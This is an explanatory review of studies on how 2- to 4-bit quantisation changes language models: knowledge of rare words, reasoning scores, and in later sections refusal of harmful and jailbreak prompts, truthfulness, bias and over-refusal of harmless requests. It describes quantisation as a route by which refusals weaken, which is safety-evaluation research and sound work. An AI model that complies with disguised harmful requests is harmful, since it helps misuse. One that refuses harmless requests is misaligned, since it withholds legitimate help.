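Benchmarks like GSM8K combine several abilities. Singh and colleagues tried to separate two that normally go together, using a word and knowing what it means. They chose 429 rare English words, such as "gasconade" and "recondite", and gave each model two tasks:

- In the first, the model wrote three sentences on a given topic that had to include the word. It passed if the word appeared, whether or not it made sense there. Each model did this three times per word.
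- In the second, the model defined the word in one sentence. A program looked for any of about seven accepted synonyms or phrases per word.

The 27 sets of GGUF builds, of models with 0.35 to 14 billion parameters, contained 216 files. Two language models also graded every definition without being told which file had produced it. Each model's grades matched a human reviewer's on 62 of 65 examples, and the losses based on the models' grades were usually within a few percentage points of those based on the program's.

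In the main result, which is for 2-bit files, models with fewer than 2 billion parameters gave 20% to 67% fewer correct definitions, usually several times their loss on the first task. The smallest model has no 2-bit file, so its result comes from Q3_K_M. Granite-4.0-H-1B, for example, included the required word only 2.1% less often but gave 43.6% fewer correct definitions. It no longer recognised "dirge", a mournful song, as an English word, yet it wrote "We decided to take a dirge through Europe". Most models above 3 billion parameters lost little, though three builds with between 3 and 4 billion parameters failed completely.

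At 3 bits the damage was less common and usually smaller. Of 51 files, 22 gave significantly fewer correct definitions, and 12 of those used the S recipe. Most losses were between 4% and 8%, but a few were much larger. The table shows the change in the number of correct definitions for five models, with the 2-bit results in a separate column.

| Model | 3-bit recipe | Change at 3 bits | Change at 2 bits (Q2_K) |
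|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-4.0-H-350M | Q3_K_M | −47.3% | No file |
| Granite-4.0-H-350M | Q3_K_S | −60.2% | No file |
| LFM2.5-1.2B | Q3_K_S | −22% | −49.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Q3_K_M | −47.1% | −100% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | Q3_K_M | At most −4% | −98.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Q3_K_M | −1.6% | −3.6% |

Thirteen models had at least one significantly damaged 3-bit file and could be compared across recipes. The S file was the worst in eleven of them, as expected from its smaller size.

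Defining a word is harder than copying it from the prompt, so damage might show up there first. To check this, Singh and colleagues also asked some of the models to define 100 common words. In Q3_K_M, Granite-4.0-H-350M lost 47.3% of its rare-word definitions but only 2.9% of its common-word definitions, and the smaller loss could be chance. At 2 bits, Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 80% of the definitions it had known in the rarest third of the list and 53% in the least rare third.

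The researchers suggest that a model stores rare words with less redundancy because it saw them less often in training. The ability to copy a word may survive because it depends more on the output matrix, which llama.cpp stores at higher precision. They did not examine the weights to test either idea. The pattern may not apply to all knowledge. They describe a 2026 study by Wu and colleagues in which compressed models of 8 to 9 billion parameters lost more accuracy on questions about popular people and things than on questions about obscure ones.

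Across the models with usable 2-bit files, the loss of definitions correlated much more strongly with parameter count (rank correlation 0.72) than with tokeniser vocabulary size (0.12). Qwen2.5-0.5B was again an exception, losing 20% compared with 67% for the 1.5B model. The larger formats in its nominally 2-bit file probably explain much of this difference.

### When perplexity misses the loss

Singh and colleagues also measured perplexity on WikiText-2 for nine of the sets. At 2 bits, two models had nearly the same increase but very different losses:

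| Model | Increase in perplexity | Correct definitions lost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.7% | 3.6% |
| Granite-4.0-H-1B | 47.6% | 43.6% |

Ordinary text contains few rare words, so perplexity mostly measures how well the model predicts common ones. Larger increases in perplexity at 2 bits still went with larger losses of definitions across all nine sets, with a rank correlation of 0.96. Perplexity is useful for spotting a badly damaged file, but the researchers found no threshold that shows how many definitions a model has lost.

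Qwen2.5-3B is the clearest 3-bit example. Quantising it to Q3_K_M raised its perplexity by 70.1% to 15.38, and the quantised model defined 47% of the rare words. The 16-bit Qwen2.5-0.5B had almost the same perplexity, 15.29, but defined 68%. The two models use the same tokeniser, so their perplexities are comparable.

### Reasoning models

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, tested reasoning models that DeepSeek made by training Qwen and Llama models on the output of its much larger model, R1. They quantised these models with AWQ and GPTQ instead of GGUF. Each group of 128 weights also stored a shared scale factor and offset, which brought "3-bit" to roughly 3.2 bits per weight in the quantised matrices, still well below Q3_K_M's usual average of about 4.

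The table gives the AWQ results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. AIME-120 contains four years of AIME problems, and LiveCodeBench contains recent problems from programming contests.

| Benchmark | 16-bit original | 4-bit AWQ | 3-bit AWQ | Change at 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 91.43 | 90.67 | 89.01 | −2.42 |
| MATH-500 | 94.60 | 91.00 | 89.80 | −4.80 |
| AIME-120 | 45.00 | 43.33 | 30.00 | −15.00 |
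| GPQA Diamond | 50.00 | 50.00 | 48.48 | −1.52 |
| LiveCodeBench | 35.45 | 35.82 | 25.37 | −10.08 |

Losses increase with difficulty across the three mathematics tests, and the harder problems also need longer solutions. GPQA Diamond is difficult too, but it is multiple-choice.

Smaller reasoning models lost more. 3-bit AWQ lowered the average score across the five benchmarks by 16.6 points for the 1.5B model, 6.8 for the 7B, 5.3 for the 14B and 3.2 for the 32B. The 3-bit models also tended to write longer answers, especially the smallest one. Making the 3-bit models reason for longer raised their scores, but generally by less than it did for the 16-bit originals.

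Liu and colleagues also report that models trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own answers, lose more accuracy under quantisation than those trained on another model's answers. On AIME-120, 3-bit AWQ lowered the score of QwQ-32B, a reinforcement-learning model, by 15 points and that of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B by 10. The difference is only six problems out of 120, and the models' training also differed in other ways, so this comparison is weak evidence about the training method.

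### The same 32B model in llama.cpp

Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative Analysis of Performance Drop in DeepSeek Model Quantization*, tested a Q3_K_M GGUF file of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. It scored lower than the original model by 0.2 points on MATH-500, 1.7 on GPQA and 1.9 on LiveCodeBench, but 1.7 points higher on AIME 2024. The gain is probably due to chance, because that test has only 30 problems and the 3-bit file's scores varied by several points between runs.

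These losses are smaller than those from 3-bit AWQ, which lowered the same model's scores by about 3 points on LiveCodeBench and 10 on the larger AIME set. The extra bits in Q3_K_M probably explain much of the difference. The two studies used different software and slightly different sets of problems, but the gap is still a good reason not to apply losses from "3-bit" AWQ or GPTQ directly to a Q3_K_M file.

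A large model can still lose some reasoning ability in this format, and a smaller one can lose more, as Qwen3-8B did on AIME problems. Singh and colleagues also cite Zhou and colleagues, who fitted scaling laws to 293 versions of Qwen3 and Llama 3 models quantised with various settings. Zhou's results suggest that reasoning depends most on the number of bits, while memorised knowledge depends most on how much calibration data the quantiser uses.

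### Very large mixture-of-experts models

DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 each have 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek released them with 8-bit weights, so Zhao and colleagues had no 16-bit original as a baseline. They compared llama.cpp's Q3_K_M with the 8-bit models on commercial services and with their own 3-bit recipe, DQ3_K_M.

Q3_K_M uses Q4_K for the `ffn_down` matrices of all the routed experts, each of which processes only some tokens. DQ3_K_M stores about three quarters of these weights in Q3_K instead. It uses part of the saved space to give more bits to the attention matrices and the shared expert, which processes every token. This reduces the model's size from 298 GB to 281 GB and its average from 3.81 to 3.59 bits per weight.

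| Benchmark | R1, 8-bit | R1, Q3_K_M | R1, DQ3_K_M | V3-0324, 8-bit | V3-0324, Q3_K_M | V3-0324, DQ3_K_M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 69.58 | 65.80 | 68.95 | 60.48 | 59.98 | 60.23 |
| LiveCodeBench | 64.16 | 61.95 | 63.15 | 49.73 | 46.23 | 47.89 |
| MMLU (English) | 90.99 | 89.87 | 91.03 | 89.08 | 88.47 | 88.93 |
| CMMLU (Chinese) | 90.37 | 89.85 | 90.17 | 86.13 | 85.28 | 85.99 |
| C-Eval (Chinese) | 92.20 | 91.60 | 91.80 | 89.60 | 88.90 | 89.10 |
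| Average of nine benchmarks | 83.48 | 81.44 | 83.03 | 76.66 | 75.24 | 76.43 |

V3-0324 is a March 2025 update of V3. On average, R1 and V3-0324 lost about 2.0 and 1.4 points with Q3_K_M, but 0.5 and 0.2 with the smaller DQ3_K_M file. DQ3_K_M did better on both models, so the difference is unlikely to be chance, and the choice of tensors can matter more than 17 GB of extra space. The researchers' headline figures for R1 show a smaller loss because they weight the three large multiple-choice tests more heavily than the reasoning tests.

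The commercial services are an imperfect baseline because they may use different software and settings. For the original V3, the 4-bit GGUF file scored slightly higher than the commercial service, which suggests that differences of half a point mean little.

Two-bit results for the same family varied even more with the recipe. R1 averaged 82.6 in Unsloth's 2-bit build (2.7 bits per weight), higher than in the standard Q3_K_M file. V3-0324 averaged 65.9 in a standard 2-bit recipe, 10.8 points below its 8-bit version. Because these are different models, the recipe may not explain all of the difference between their 2-bit results.

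Small mixture-of-experts models also lost relatively little in the rare-word test. LFM2-8B-A1B stores 8.3 billion parameters but uses about 1.5 billion per token. In Q2_K it lost 9% of its definitions, far less than most ordinary models that use a similar number per token. Singh and colleagues suggest that total capacity protects a model's knowledge even when most of it is idle for any given token. The study included only two such models, so this remains a hypothesis.

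A trillion-parameter model can still lose quality well below 3 bits. In qtum's comparison on Hugging Face, a build of Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion parameters) at about 1.7 bits per weight had 43% higher perplexity on WikiText-2 than a reference build that kept the experts in their original 4-bit format. Neither build is a 3-bit file. The reference perplexity was only 1.35, so the model has probably memorised much of this text. The increase may therefore partly reflect the loss of memorised passages.

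### Coding, long tasks and other languages

3-bit quantisation can lower scores more on difficult programming problems than on easy ones. V3-0324 in Q3_K_M lost 3.5 points on LiveCodeBench but only 0.9 on MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises. But R1 lost about 2.2 points on each, so difficulty does not explain every result. Even short exercises can be difficult for small models, which may be why the 1B and 1.5B models in the first table lost around a quarter or more of their HumanEval scores.

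In these programming tests, the model writes one finished solution. A coding agent has to read files, call tools and correct its own mistakes over many steps, and a small loss at each step could add up. Good scores on AIME or LiveCodeBench show that a 3-bit model can write a long answer, but these benchmarks do not test whether it can find the passage it needs in a long document in its prompt.

Zhao and colleagues found that 3-bit quantisation reduced scores in Chinese only slightly more than in English. Across R1, both versions of V3 and the 32B model, Q3_K_M lowered scores by an average of 0.6 points on the English MMLU and 0.7 on each of the two Chinese exams, C-Eval and CMMLU. At 2 bits, V3-0324 lost 16 points on C-Eval but only 4.6 on CMMLU, so weaker Chinese alone is unlikely to explain the larger drop.

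These models saw a great deal of Chinese in training, so the result may not hold for languages with less training text. Singh and colleagues cite a study by Marie and Fujita in which aggressive quantisation disproportionately damaged machine translation for such languages. Multiple-choice exams may also miss errors that a fluent speaker would notice. Singh and colleagues also describe a study by Marchisio and colleagues in which quantisation lowered Japanese scores on automatic tests by an average of 1.7%, while human evaluators reported a 16.0% drop on realistic prompts.

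## Whether low-bit models still refuse harmful requests

The benchmarks in the last two sections don't test whether a model refuses harmful requests, so a 3-bit copy could score well on them and still be easier to misuse than the original. Direct tests of refusal in 3-bit GGUF files are scarce. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested six such files, all made with the smallest recipe, Q3_K_S. Most refused about as often as their originals, but one refused clearly less often on one of two measures.

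### Six models in 51 combinations

Kadadekar tested six models: Llama-3.2-1B and 3B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and 7B, Phi-2 (2.8 billion parameters) and Mistral-7B. Each was run in seven GGUF formats, from 16 bits down to Q2_K, except the two 7B models, which started at Q8_0. The study also included 4-bit copies made with AWQ, which rescales important weights before rounding, and with GPTQ, which adjusts later weights to offset rounding errors. In total, there were 40 GGUF files, 6 GPTQ copies and 5 AWQ copies, because the AWQ conversion of Phi-2 failed.

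Each copy answered 735 quality-test prompts, covering tasks such as summarising, answering questions, coding and creative writing. Two of the main quality scores, BERTScore and ROUGE-L, compare each reply with a reference answer. BERTScore compares the meanings of their words using another language model's internal representations, and ROUGE-L measures the longest series of words that both contain in the same order.

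Another 468 prompts tested safety:

- 100 harmful requests from a collection called AdvBench
- 120 jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request to get around a refusal
- 50 questions from TruthfulQA
- 198 questions from BBQ, a test of social stereotypes

Banterhearts' *Technical Report 134 v3* (2026) appears to describe the same experiment as Kadadekar's paper, with the same total of 48,603 replies and matching changes in refusal. It also gives each model's refusal rates, which Kadadekar's paper leaves out.

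### Counting refusals by phrase and by judge

Kadadekar measured refusal in two ways. For the "direct" rate, a program searched each reply for about 15 typical refusal phrases. For the judged rate, a second language model classified each reply as a refusal or compliance.

The phrase count misses refusals that use other words. Mistral-7B tends to hedge, so the program found a listed phrase in only 24% of the 8-bit copy's replies, while the judge counted 91% as refusals. The table gives both rates, in per cent, for Q3_K_S and for the baseline, which is the 8-bit copy for the two 7B models and the 16-bit original for the others.

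| Model | Phrases, baseline | Phrases, Q3_K_S | Judge, baseline | Judge, Q3_K_S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 93.6 | 80.0 | 100.0 | 96.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 76.4 | 95.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 84.1 | 84.5 | 91.8 | 93.6 |
| Phi-2 | 58.6 | 56.4 | 70.0 | 78.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 23.6 | 19.1 | 91.3 | 90.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93.2 | 84.5 | 99.8 | 100.0 |
| Average | 71.6 | 69.9 | 92.2 | 93.0 |

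Kadadekar reports that judged refusal rates changed by at most 8.18 points at Q3_K_S. That figure matches the change for Phi-2, which refused more often after quantisation. The largest fall in the judged rates was 3.6 points, for Llama-3.2-1B.

Llama-3.2-1B also has the largest fall in the phrase count, at 13.6 points (30 of 220 replies), but the judge counted only 8 fewer refusals. If the judge counted every reply with a listed phrase as a refusal, the other 22 replies still refused but in different words. For Llama-3.2-3B, the phrase count rose by 18.6 points, although the judge had already counted every reply from the original model as a refusal.

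The judged rate may be too high for a badly damaged model, because a judge with only two labels may record unusable replies as refusals. This could affect Llama-3.2-1B in particular. Ollama's Q3_K_S build of that model is one of the seven that Patodiya found non-functional, and Kadadekar also ran the GGUF files in Ollama, though possibly not the same build. At Q2_K, the model's phrase count fell to 36.8% while its judged rate stayed at 97.7%. A third label for unusable replies would show how much of that gap they explain.

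### How precise the rates are

Each refusal rate is based on 220 replies, 100 to plain requests and 120 to jailbreak prompts. At a rate of 80%, the standard error is 2.7 points, so the 95% confidence interval extends about 5 points either way. Llama-3.2-1B's refusal rate by phrase count fell 13.6 points, from 93.6% to 80.0%. If the two counts are independent, the standard error of that difference is about 3.2 points. The fall is more than four times as large, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

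Banterhearts gives a detection limit of 18.3 points for changes in refusal rate, meaning that a test would detect a true change of that size 80% of the time. A smaller observed change can still be significant. The limit also seems too high for these rates, because it corresponds to about 120 prompts and a refusal rate near 50%, whereas 220 prompts would lower it to about 13 points.

The fall in Llama-3.2-1B's judged refusal rate is also hard to explain by chance. The original model refused all 220 prompts, so all eight changes were losses. If gains and losses were equally likely, this would happen only 0.4% of the time. Phi-2's judged gain of 8.2 points is less certain, at about two standard errors. These calculations cover only sampling error, and a judge that misclassified a few replies could produce a change of either size.

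### Results by format

The next table compares the formats. The column showing the largest fall in the phrase count comes from Banterhearts, and the other columns come from Kadadekar. The fifth column counts copies whose phrase count fell by at least 10 points while their BERTScore rose or stayed within about 2 points of the baseline. The last column counts copies that failed Kadadekar's overall safety screen.

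| Format | Copies tested | Largest fall in phrase count (points) | Largest change in judged refusal, up or down (points) | Refusal fell, quality held | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 4 | 1.8 | 2.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Q6_K | 6 | 4.5 | 1.82 | 0 | 0 |
| Q5_K_M | 6 | 1.8 | 2.73 | 0 | 0 |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 10.0 | 2.73 | 0 | 1 |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 13.6 | 8.18 | 1 | 1 |
| Q2_K | 6 | 56.8 | 16.36 | 2 | 3 |
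| AWQ (4-bit) | 5 | 61.8 | 56.82 | 3 | 4 |
| GPTQ (4-bit) | 6 | 68.2 | 51.36 | 4 | 5 |

Within the GGUF formats, the large losses start at 2 bits. The average phrase count fell from 71.6% to 69.9% at Q3_K_S and to 52.0% at Q2_K. The judged average at Q2_K was 89.8%, only 2.4 points below the baseline. The largest judged change at Q2_K is 16.36 points in the paper but 9.09 in the technical report.

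Six Q3_K_S files are too small a basis for conclusions about 3-bit quantisation in general. The study did not test Q3_K_M, Q3_K_L, any IQ3 format or any model above 8 billion parameters. Neither account mentions an importance matrix, which can determine whether a small model works at all at 3 bits. A calibrated Q3_K_M file of a larger model might well retain more of the original model's refusals, but these results cannot confirm that.

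### Why the AWQ and GPTQ results may not come from rounding alone

Refusal rates fell far more in the AWQ and GPTQ copies than at Q3_K_S, although the AWQ and GPTQ copies store most weights at higher precision. With GPTQ, Llama-3.2-1B's refusal rate fell from 93.6% to 25.5% when measured by phrase matching and from 100% to 55.7% when measured by the judge. Phi-2's fell from 58.6% to 3.2% by phrase matching and from 70.0% to 41.9% by the judge. Banterhearts concludes that the format matters more than the number of bits.

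However, Llama-3.2-1B's quality score on ROUGE-L rose by about 26 points with AWQ and 27 with GPTQ, far more than rounding errors could plausibly add. Banterhearts suggests that the models wrote longer and more fluent text because they had stopped refusing harmful requests. But Kadadekar measured quality on ordinary tasks such as summarising and coding, where the original model had little to refuse.

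A difference in software is another possible cause. The GGUF files and the baseline for both groups ran in Ollama, but the AWQ and GPTQ copies ran in Transformers. Banterhearts states that the prompt templates were the same, but the programs may still have prepared the text differently, and in Patodiya's tests a missing chat template was enough to ruin most of DeepSeek-Coder's answers. Running the 16-bit originals in Transformers and counting their refusals would separate the effect of the software from that of quantisation.

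The Llama baselines were probably also scored by a different judge from their AWQ and GPTQ copies. Banterhearts used Qwen2.5-7B to judge the first batch of replies and Gemma 3 12B for later ones. The 3,780 labels that remain from the first judge are exactly the number needed for the refusal and truthfulness prompts of the two Llama models' 14 GGUF files. Comparisons among the GGUF files of one model are unaffected. Gemma judged all the replies in the Phi-2 and Qwen2.5-1.5B comparisons, and both models still lost close to 30 points with GPTQ.

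### Other audits, mostly at 4 and 8 bits

A larger audit, *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026), found that AWQ did little to weaken safety. It tested nine instruction-tuned models at 16 bits, in 8-bit GPTQ and in 4-bit AWQ. Six language models judged about 322,000 replies. The main measure was attack success, the share of harmful prompts that received a harmful reply. It stayed level or fell for seven of the nine models in 4-bit AWQ.

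The clearest exception was SmolLM3-3B, which had the weakest protection at 16 bits. The success rate of attacks on it nearly doubled, from 18.5% to 36.0%. Users of a model that already refuses unreliably therefore have more reason to test a quantised copy.

Prasad and Pal also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how often the software picks less probable tokens. Kadadekar's tests used a temperature of zero, at which the software always picks the most probable token. Higher temperatures made the vulnerable models' decisions much less stable, even where average attack success changed only modestly. The measure of instability reached 53% at a temperature of 1. Quantisation and temperature together usually did no more damage than the sum of their separate effects. People who chat with a GGUF model often use a temperature above zero, so testing one reply per prompt at zero may make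 the model look more consistent than it will be in use.

Earlier studies also disagree. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) describes the evidence on post-training quantisation as inconclusive. According to its review of earlier work, Kumar and colleagues found that moderate quantisation could make models more resistant to jailbreaks, but excessive quantisation made them more vulnerable. Belkhiter and colleagues found that quantised models were more resistant to attacks transferred from other models but more vulnerable to direct attacks, and Chen and colleagues found that quantisation could weaken safety training.

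Al Hakim and colleagues, however, tested safety in English, Korean and Arabic and report that quantisation reduced it, especially in Korean and Arabic. Their quantisation methods included AWQ, GPTQ and several 8-bit schemes, but no GGUF format. Kadadekar's prompts were all in English, so a 3-bit file that passed those tests could still refuse less often in Korean or Arabic.

### Whether a quality score can replace a safety test

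Kadadekar mainly asked whether a developer could skip safety tests if a quantised model still scored well on quality, and concluded that they could not. The main evidence is ten quantised copies in which the phrase count fell by at least 10 points while BERTScore held up. Kadadekar calls these "hidden-danger" or "near-hidden-danger" cases. Seven were AWQ or GPTQ copies. The three GGUF cases were Llama-3.2-1B in Q3_K_S, and Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B in Q2_K.

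The only 3-bit case is weaker than it first appears. Llama-3.2-1B's BERTScore rose by 0.98 points in Q3_K_S, which shows only that its replies stayed similar to the reference answers. If the file was as damaged as the one in Patodiya's tests, a better quality test would have detected the damage. The three GGUF files' judged rates fell by 3.6, 3.7 and 8.4 points, all below the 10-point limit.

As a check, Kadadekar had Claude Sonnet 4 relabel 11,470 replies. It agreed with the first judge on 89.9% of them, and none of the ten cases changed category. Where the two differed, Claude was usually stricter about replies that added a disclaimer to harmful content. This supports the first judge's labels. However, the 10-point limit applies to the phrase count, so the check does not show how often a lost phrase meant a lost refusal.

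A second argument in the paper concerns correlations. For every one of 36 pairs of a quality measure and a safety measure, the correlation across formats was positive for some models and negative for others. That may sound like strong evidence that quality and safety move in opposite directions in some models, but noise alone would produce nearly the same result. If there were no relationship, the chance that all six models would have the same sign is

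2 × (½)⁶ ≈ 0.03

so about 35 of the 36 pairs would be mixed anyway. Banterhearts lists the correlations between BERTScore and the phrase count, each from five to eight copies of one model. Only one of the six, 0.94 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, is significant at the 5% level, and there quality and refusal fell together.

Tests outside this dataset also show that a model can lose refusals with little change in perplexity. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* reports tests of eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters on 1,894 prompts. Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals while its perplexity rose by only 3%. That loss came from quantising the key-value cache, so it does not measure the effect of 3-bit weights. *Alignment‑Aware Quantization for LLM Safety* (2025) similarly argues that quantisation methods that aim only for low perplexity can weaken refusals. It proposes a method that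 also keeps the model's behaviour close to the instruction-tuned original and away from the version before instruction tuning.

Kadadekar proposes a quick check to decide which files need a full safety test. It scores how much a model's refusals have changed in style, for example whether they still begin with the same words. All ten cases scored above the chosen limit, and 23 of the 45 quantised copies scored below it. But the phrase count also depends on wording, so the two measures would tend to agree even if many of those replies still refused. Kadadekar set the limit using the same 45 copies and recommends recalibrating it for other models and tests.

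### Truthfulness and social bias

Kadadekar's truthfulness results are weak evidence because each copy answered only 50 questions. A score near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points, and Banterhearts gives a detection limit of 27.7 points. The only Q4_K_M file that failed the safety screen was Phi-2's, after its truthfulness score rose by 11 points. That change was an improvement and is within sampling error, so the number of rejected files is a poor measure of a format's safety.

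Kurt's benchmark is better evidence for 3-bit GGUF files. In it, none of the three Q3_K variants significantly changed Llama-3.1-8B's TruthfulQA score. But the model only had to rank listed answers, so the scores do not show whether quantisation makes it write more falsehoods in its own words.

The BBQ questions ask about people from different social groups, and a program counted how often each model avoided the stereotyped answer. At Q3_K_S this rate rose for three models and fell by at most 3.5 points for the other three:

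| Model | Baseline | Q3_K_S | Q2_K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 89.4% | 99.5% | 73.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.5% | 94.4% | 78.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 85.4% | 89.9% | 90.4% |
| Phi-2 | 84.8% | 91.9% | 99.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 83.8% | 80.3% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98.5% | 97.5% | 99.0% |

Llama-3.2-1B's rise of 10.1 points is too large to be chance, but the model has not necessarily become fairer, because a copy that answers "unknown" to everything or writes nonsense also avoids the stereotype. The judge gave lower scores than the program, with the 16-bit Phi-2 getting 60.4% instead of 84.8%.

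Al Hakim and colleagues measured more closely how five quantisation methods, at 4 or 8 bits, affect bias in 7- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Gemma, Llama and Qwen. One of their tests, CrowS-Pairs, compares the probabilities a model gives to a stereotyped sentence and a similar sentence without the stereotype. A model with no overall preference would give the stereotyped sentence the higher probability in 50% of pairs. The 16-bit Llama-3.1-8B did so in 65.1% of English pairs, compared with 66.1% after GPTQ and 64.3% after AWQ.

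The researchers conclude that quantisation consistently makes models less fair, but the results on this test are mixed. In English, 11 of the 15 quantised copies moved closer to 50%. In French, nine moved further away, eight of them by no more than 0.6 points. As with benchmark scores, an average like this can also stay level while many individual answers change.

### Refusing harmless requests

A quantised model could also start refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer process. A test that uses only harmful prompts cannot detect this, because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score.

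Kadadekar classifies a copy as over-refusing if its refusal rate rises by at least 5 points while quality falls by at least 5. No copy met both conditions. The refusals are all replies to harmful prompts, so this result does not show that the models still answer harmless ones. Banterhearts describes the higher phrase count of Llama-3.2-3B in Q3_K_S as over-refusal, but the judge counted every reply as a refusal at 16 bits too. The extra phrases could come from a change of wording, and only a set of harmless prompts would show whether the 3-bit copy has become more cautious.

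## Why refusal changes, and why the direction is hard to predict

Some quantised models refuse fewer harmful requests than their originals, while others refuse more. One of the two main explanations is that refusal is fragile, so any large enough disturbance of the weights weakens it. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) lists quantisation alongside random noise and hardware faults as changes that may be enough to degrade a model's safety behaviour. In a broader version, some models might become more cautious instead, but a given model would respond the same way to any disturbance of that size.

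The second explanation is that the change in refusal depends on the pattern of the rounding errors, meaning which weights rounding increases, which it decreases, and by how much. Two files of the same model could then have equally large errors but change refusal in opposite directions. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) tested the two explanations against each other on 4-bit copies of three small models.

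### Decision margins

Under either explanation, a small error changes some replies and leaves most unchanged, because some choices between tokens are much closer than others. Suppose the first token of a reply determines whether the model refuses. This is a simplification, but Kaya cites work by Qi and colleagues showing that refusal depends mostly on the first few tokens. The margin is the score for refusing minus the score for complying, and the model refuses if it is positive. Quantisation flips the decision when it shifts the margin enough to change its sign.

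| Request | Score for refusing | Score for complying | Margin | Margin with an error of −0.7 | Margin with an error of +0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful | 14.2 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 3.9 |
| Harmful but disguised | 12.6 | 12.1 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| Harmless but suspicious | 11.8 | 12.1 | −0.3 | −1.0 | 0.4 |

An error of −0.7 makes the model comply with the disguised request, and an error of +0.7 makes it refuse the harmless one. In both cases, the model still refuses the openly harmful request.

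If the errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ, the chance of a flip is

P(flip) = Φ( −|m| ÷ σ )

where m is the margin and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For σ = 0.7, the chance is 24% at a margin of 0.5 and about two in a million at a margin of 3.2.

*The Vulnerability Window* (Shewale, Kumar and Yadav, 2026) tested this formula on 4-bit reward models, which score other models' replies. Across 30 combinations of model and quantisation method, 89–100% of the flips had margins smaller than 2σ, and the formula always predicted somewhat more flips than occurred. It was less reliable for chat models that compared two replies. For one of them, it predicted flips in 23.6% of cases, but flips occurred in 37.6%. Refusal by a chat model is probably closer to this second case. Kaya cites a study by Razan and Shivam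 in which a random-noise model also predicted too few flips in refusal.

The errors may also lean in one direction. Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama studied sixteen language models and concluded that quantisation mostly shrinks margins. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) gives their proposed relationship as

m′ ≈ c × m + b

where m′ is the margin after quantisation and c is usually below one. Shrinking alone cannot cause a flip, because 0.8 × 0.5 is still positive. The offset b can. If c is 0.8 and b is −0.6, the disguised request's margin falls from 0.5 to −0.2 and the model complies. If b is +0.6, the harmless request's margin rises from −0.3 to 0.36 and the model refuses it. If the relationship holds for refusal, a model's overall change would therefore depend largely on the sign of b.

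*Sirius-Tiamat* checked the relationship on a small model that makes each decision in a single pass. A line fitted to half of 1,494 test items predicted the flip rate of the other half to within 1.3 percentage points at every bit width. The share of close decisions ranged from 4% on items similar to the model's own to 59% on public test sets.

A test's result therefore depends on how many of its prompts the model only narrowly refuses or narrowly answers. *QuantiBias* (2026) argues that refusals of openly harmful requests survive quantisation because safety training reinforces them directly and gives them wide margins. This may be why most of Kadadekar's 3-bit models refused about as often as the originals. Disguised requests, and harmless requests that resemble them, are more likely to show a change.

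### What the 4-bit copies did

Kaya quantised Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B with MLX, Apple's machine-learning software. Its default 4-bit format rounds weights, in groups of 64, to the nearest available value and uses 4.5 bits per weight. Kaya tested refusal in two ways. In one test, the software supplied the opening of a compliant reply to each of 562 harmful requests, and the model continued it. In the other, the model answered 400 jailbreak prompts without a supplied opening. Another language model judged whether each reply complied with the prompt.

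The 8-bit copies showed how much the results vary when quantisation does almost no damage. Running the same 16-bit model twice gave identical text, but in the first test the 8-bit copies gave different text for 65–93% of the requests, and the judge's verdict changed for 3–10%. The verdict changes went in both directions and nearly cancelled, so the overall rate moved by at most 1.2 points. Kaya therefore counted only a net change in the rate as an effect of quantisation.

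The table shows the net changes at 4 bits, in percentage points. A positive number means more compliance.

| Test | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing a harmful reply already begun | +6.2 | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| Complying with jailbreak prompts | −2.3 | −10.3 | +3.8 |

Only two of these changes are significant after correction for multiple tests. Qwen2.5-3B continued 24.2% of the harmful replies, up from 18.0%. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of the jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0%. It stopped complying with 54 prompts and started complying with 13 others.

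The size of the Qwen2.5-3B effect is uncertain. Kaya also labelled 800 replies from the first test by hand, without knowing which copy had written them, and estimated an increase of 19.4 points for this model, with a 95% interval from 6 to 33. Much of the disagreement with the judge was over replies cut off at the 128-token limit just after they began to comply.

The Llama-3.2-3B result is more reliable because Kaya found it on two separate sets of prompts. Compliance fell by 14.5 points on the first set of 200, and Kaya then confirmed the drop on a second set of 400. Qwen3-4B had seemed to become 10 points more compliant on the first set, but most of that change disappeared on the second.

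Llama-3.2-3B also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, 15.2% instead of 9.5%, so it had not become better at recognising harm. It refused ordinary harmless requests about as often as before. The 4-bit Qwen3-4B refused fewer of the harmless jailbreak-style requests, 12.4% instead of 21.0%. Kaya had not planned this comparison in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main tests.

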